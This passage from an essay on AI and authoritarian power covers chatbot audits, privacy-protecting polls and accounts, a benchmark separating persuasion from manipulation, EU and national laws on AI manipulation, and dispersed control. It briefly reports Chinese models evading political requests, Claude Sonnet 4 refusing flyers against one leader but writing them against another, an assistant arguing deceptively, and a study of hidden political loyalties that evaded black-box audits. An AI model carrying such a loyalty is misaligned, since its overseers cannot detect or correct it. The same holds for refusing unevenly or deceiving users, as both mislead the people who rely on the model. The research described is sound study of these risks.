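Auditors can test the finished model by asking the same questions in several languages. An audit in English alone would miss a lot, since Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded political requests far more often when asked in Chinese. Raters should not know which language each answer came from, and some questions should stay secret so that developers can't train a model to pass. Universities or independent bodies could run such audits, but any government could refuse to let them publish the results in its own country.

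Companies could also publish rules on political even-handedness, such as one requiring a model to help equally with two requests that differ only in which government they criticise. Anyone could check this by swapping the names. Claude Sonnet 4 would have failed this test when it wrote flyers against Donald Trump but not against Xi Jinping. A rule requiring equally favourable descriptions of governments would be harder to defend, because one government may have shot thousands of protesters and the other none.

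All these measures work only if developers are free to be honest. The measures could help someone in China who manages to reach a foreign chatbot, but a Chinese company can't adopt an even-handedness rule that contradicts the regulator.

### Honest signals of public opinion

An accurate poll can show people that they are less alone than they think, as it did for the men in the Saudi experiment, although opposing a government is much more dangerous.

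List experiments are one way to protect respondents. Another is to let each person toss a coin in private. People who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and people who get tails tell the truth. Suppose 65% say yes to "I would like a different government." About 50 of those percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who told the truth, so about 30% of the population would like a different government.

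Police who seized the answers could not tell why any particular person had said yes, but they would have more reason to suspect the people who did. In this example, about 46% of the people who said yes would like a different government, whereas nobody who followed the instructions and said no would like one. Frightened people therefore have a reason to say no whatever the coin shows, and if they do, the estimate will be too low.

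Researchers abroad could run such polls online and broadcast the results. A regime could arrest local interviewers, block the surveys or publish flattering polls of its own. But officials sometimes release inconvenient numbers, as they did with the Iranian survey. Iranians who read about that survey could learn that getting around the censors is normal.

Social media can also show people what others think, provided that the accounts are real. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI-run accounts to be harder to detect from their posts, but platforms can also use information the public can't see, such as which accounts share a device. As with software that looks for dissidents, even a good detector will flag many real users when fake accounts are rare. A platform that the government controls is also unlikely to remove the government's own fake accounts.

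A stricter approach is to make users prove that each account belongs to a different person, which they can do without revealing who they are. For example, an office could check a woman's identity and digitally sign a random code that she has disguised. The signature remains valid after she removes the disguise. A website can check the signature, but it can't link the code to her name, even if it compares records with the office.

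This would make it much harder for one operator to run thousands of AI accounts. It would be less effective against the officials of Zhanggong, who were real people, though it would limit each of them to one account. A government that issued the codes could also create extra ones for itself or deny them to its critics.

Many of the identity checks now spreading do not protect people's names in this way. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) warns that online anonymity is entering a crisis because both free and autocratic countries are requiring identity checks for some sites, sometimes to protect children. The bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026 would check social media users' ages only through a government identity system. According to Vesteinsson, this would effectively tie every account to a real name in a country that regularly imprisons people for what they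 post. China has required real names since at least 2012.

Private companies can expose people too. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed 70,000 photos of identity documents, which users had sent to appeal estimates of their age. The checks are also easy to evade. After Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms, 85% of the under-16s in one early study said they still used social media. Checks that teenagers can evade are unlikely to stop a government from running fake accounts, but they could still identify a careless dissident.

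### Telling influence from manipulation

A chatbot that changes someone's mind may have informed or manipulated them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. People can agree that this process is fair without agreeing on which way opinion should move. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate.

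The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

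About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, more than chance would explain. The researchers found no such pattern among the people who talked about travel.

However, the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations with chatbots hardly changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

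The benchmark measures how much people's opinions change and in which direction, but not how the chatbot changed them. If deliberation increases support for a carbon tax, a chatbot that increases support by inventing statistics would pass. None of the six models had instructions to manipulate anyone, so the study doesn't show that a manipulative chatbot would fail. An honest chatbot could also fail if it mentioned an important fact that the briefing materials had left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating each large difference, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

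Regulators and companies in free countries could use the benchmark as a warning sign. It needs recent deliberative polls, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it. The benchmark would be of little use in an autocracy, where the government could write the briefing materials, choose the experts and announce that its chatbots had passed.

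### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Other EU laws already restrict manipulation that uses personal data or takes place on online platforms.

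Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Amendments to the Act began to apply on 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). They postpone the rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and add new banned practices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement doesn't affect the ban on manipulation.

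The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is a large gap, because a government that secretly used chatbots to influence its citizens might claim to be protecting them from foreign propaganda.

The requirement of significant harm also makes the ban hard to apply to politics. A regulator can show that a chatbot harmed someone by talking her out of her savings, but would find it harder to show that it harmed her by changing her opinion on taxes. Velez and colleagues' assistant used deceptive methods to argue about basic income, but it isn't obvious what significant harm this did.

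Enforcement depends partly on the governments that the ban might need to restrain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss the role of market surveillance authorities, which member states appoint. An increasingly authoritarian government could appoint a lenient authority. However, the 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office a larger role.

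### When rules against manipulation become censorship

Whoever enforces a rule against manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulation, and may include criticism. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate someone without permission or to spread disinformation deliberately. The law exempted journalism, but according to Vesteinsson, the authorities used it in May 2026 to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

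India began requiring labels on AI-generated content in February 2026. But the same rules give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content flagged by the authorities. That leaves little time to check whether a complaint is justified, so platforms are likely to delete satire and journalism to be safe. Russia has gone further by declaring "external information influences" a threat to its internet and giving its communications regulator new censorship powers to deal with them.

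Supporters of such laws can reply that doing nothing lets anyone who can afford a persuasive chatbot influence public opinion unchecked. A rule is less dangerous if it targets methods instead of opinions. A court can check whether a company disclosed that an account was automated without deciding whether its posts were true. But the Mexican case shows that a rule about methods is not enough by itself, because the rule there let officials treat an embarrassing video as a fake. The journalists would have been safer if the law had first required the governor to prove in an independent court that AI had made the video.

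The EU's requirement of significant harm makes its ban weak against political manipulation, but it also makes the ban less useful to a government that wants to silence critics.

### Dispersed power

If people can choose among several AI providers, one owner can't easily give a whole country the same slanted answers. In Kunievsky's model, cheap persuasion also entrenches a ruler less when rivals have it too. But rival companies' models may influence people in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models they tested affected people's opinions. This may only mean that the models gave similar reasonable arguments about American policy, but if they shared a blind spot, switching between them would not reveal it. A government can also undermine competition by requiring every provider to have a licence, as China does.

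MacAskill is more concerned that leaders could take power with AI systems that obey them personally. He suggests buying military AI from several providers, having several branches of government oversee it, and requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Strong security could also prevent senior executives from secretly changing the systems.

Some loyalties trained into AI systems might be hard to find afterward. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside audits seldom found a hidden loyalty to a politician, but inspecting the training data revealed it. Governments could therefore demand access to the training data before they buy a system for the army or police. This safeguard would do little for people whose ruler already chooses both the suppliers and the inspectors.

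Time limits could make it harder to turn a temporary power into a permanent one. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless someone reauthorises them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI makes events move much faster, the limit could be a certain amount of computation instead. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

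The value of a time limit depends on who decides on renewal. Suppose an emergency power must be renewed five times, and parliament has a 30% chance of refusing each time. The power has about a 17% chance of surviving all five votes. If its holder uses the first term to fill parliament with supporters, and the chance of refusal falls to 2%, the chance of survival rises to about 90%.

In July 2025 the president of Kyrgyzstan ordered all international internet traffic to go through one state-owned company, which makes surveillance and censorship much easier. The decree called this a "temporary monopoly" that would last one year. When the year ended in August 2026, the authorities proposed extending the monopoly.
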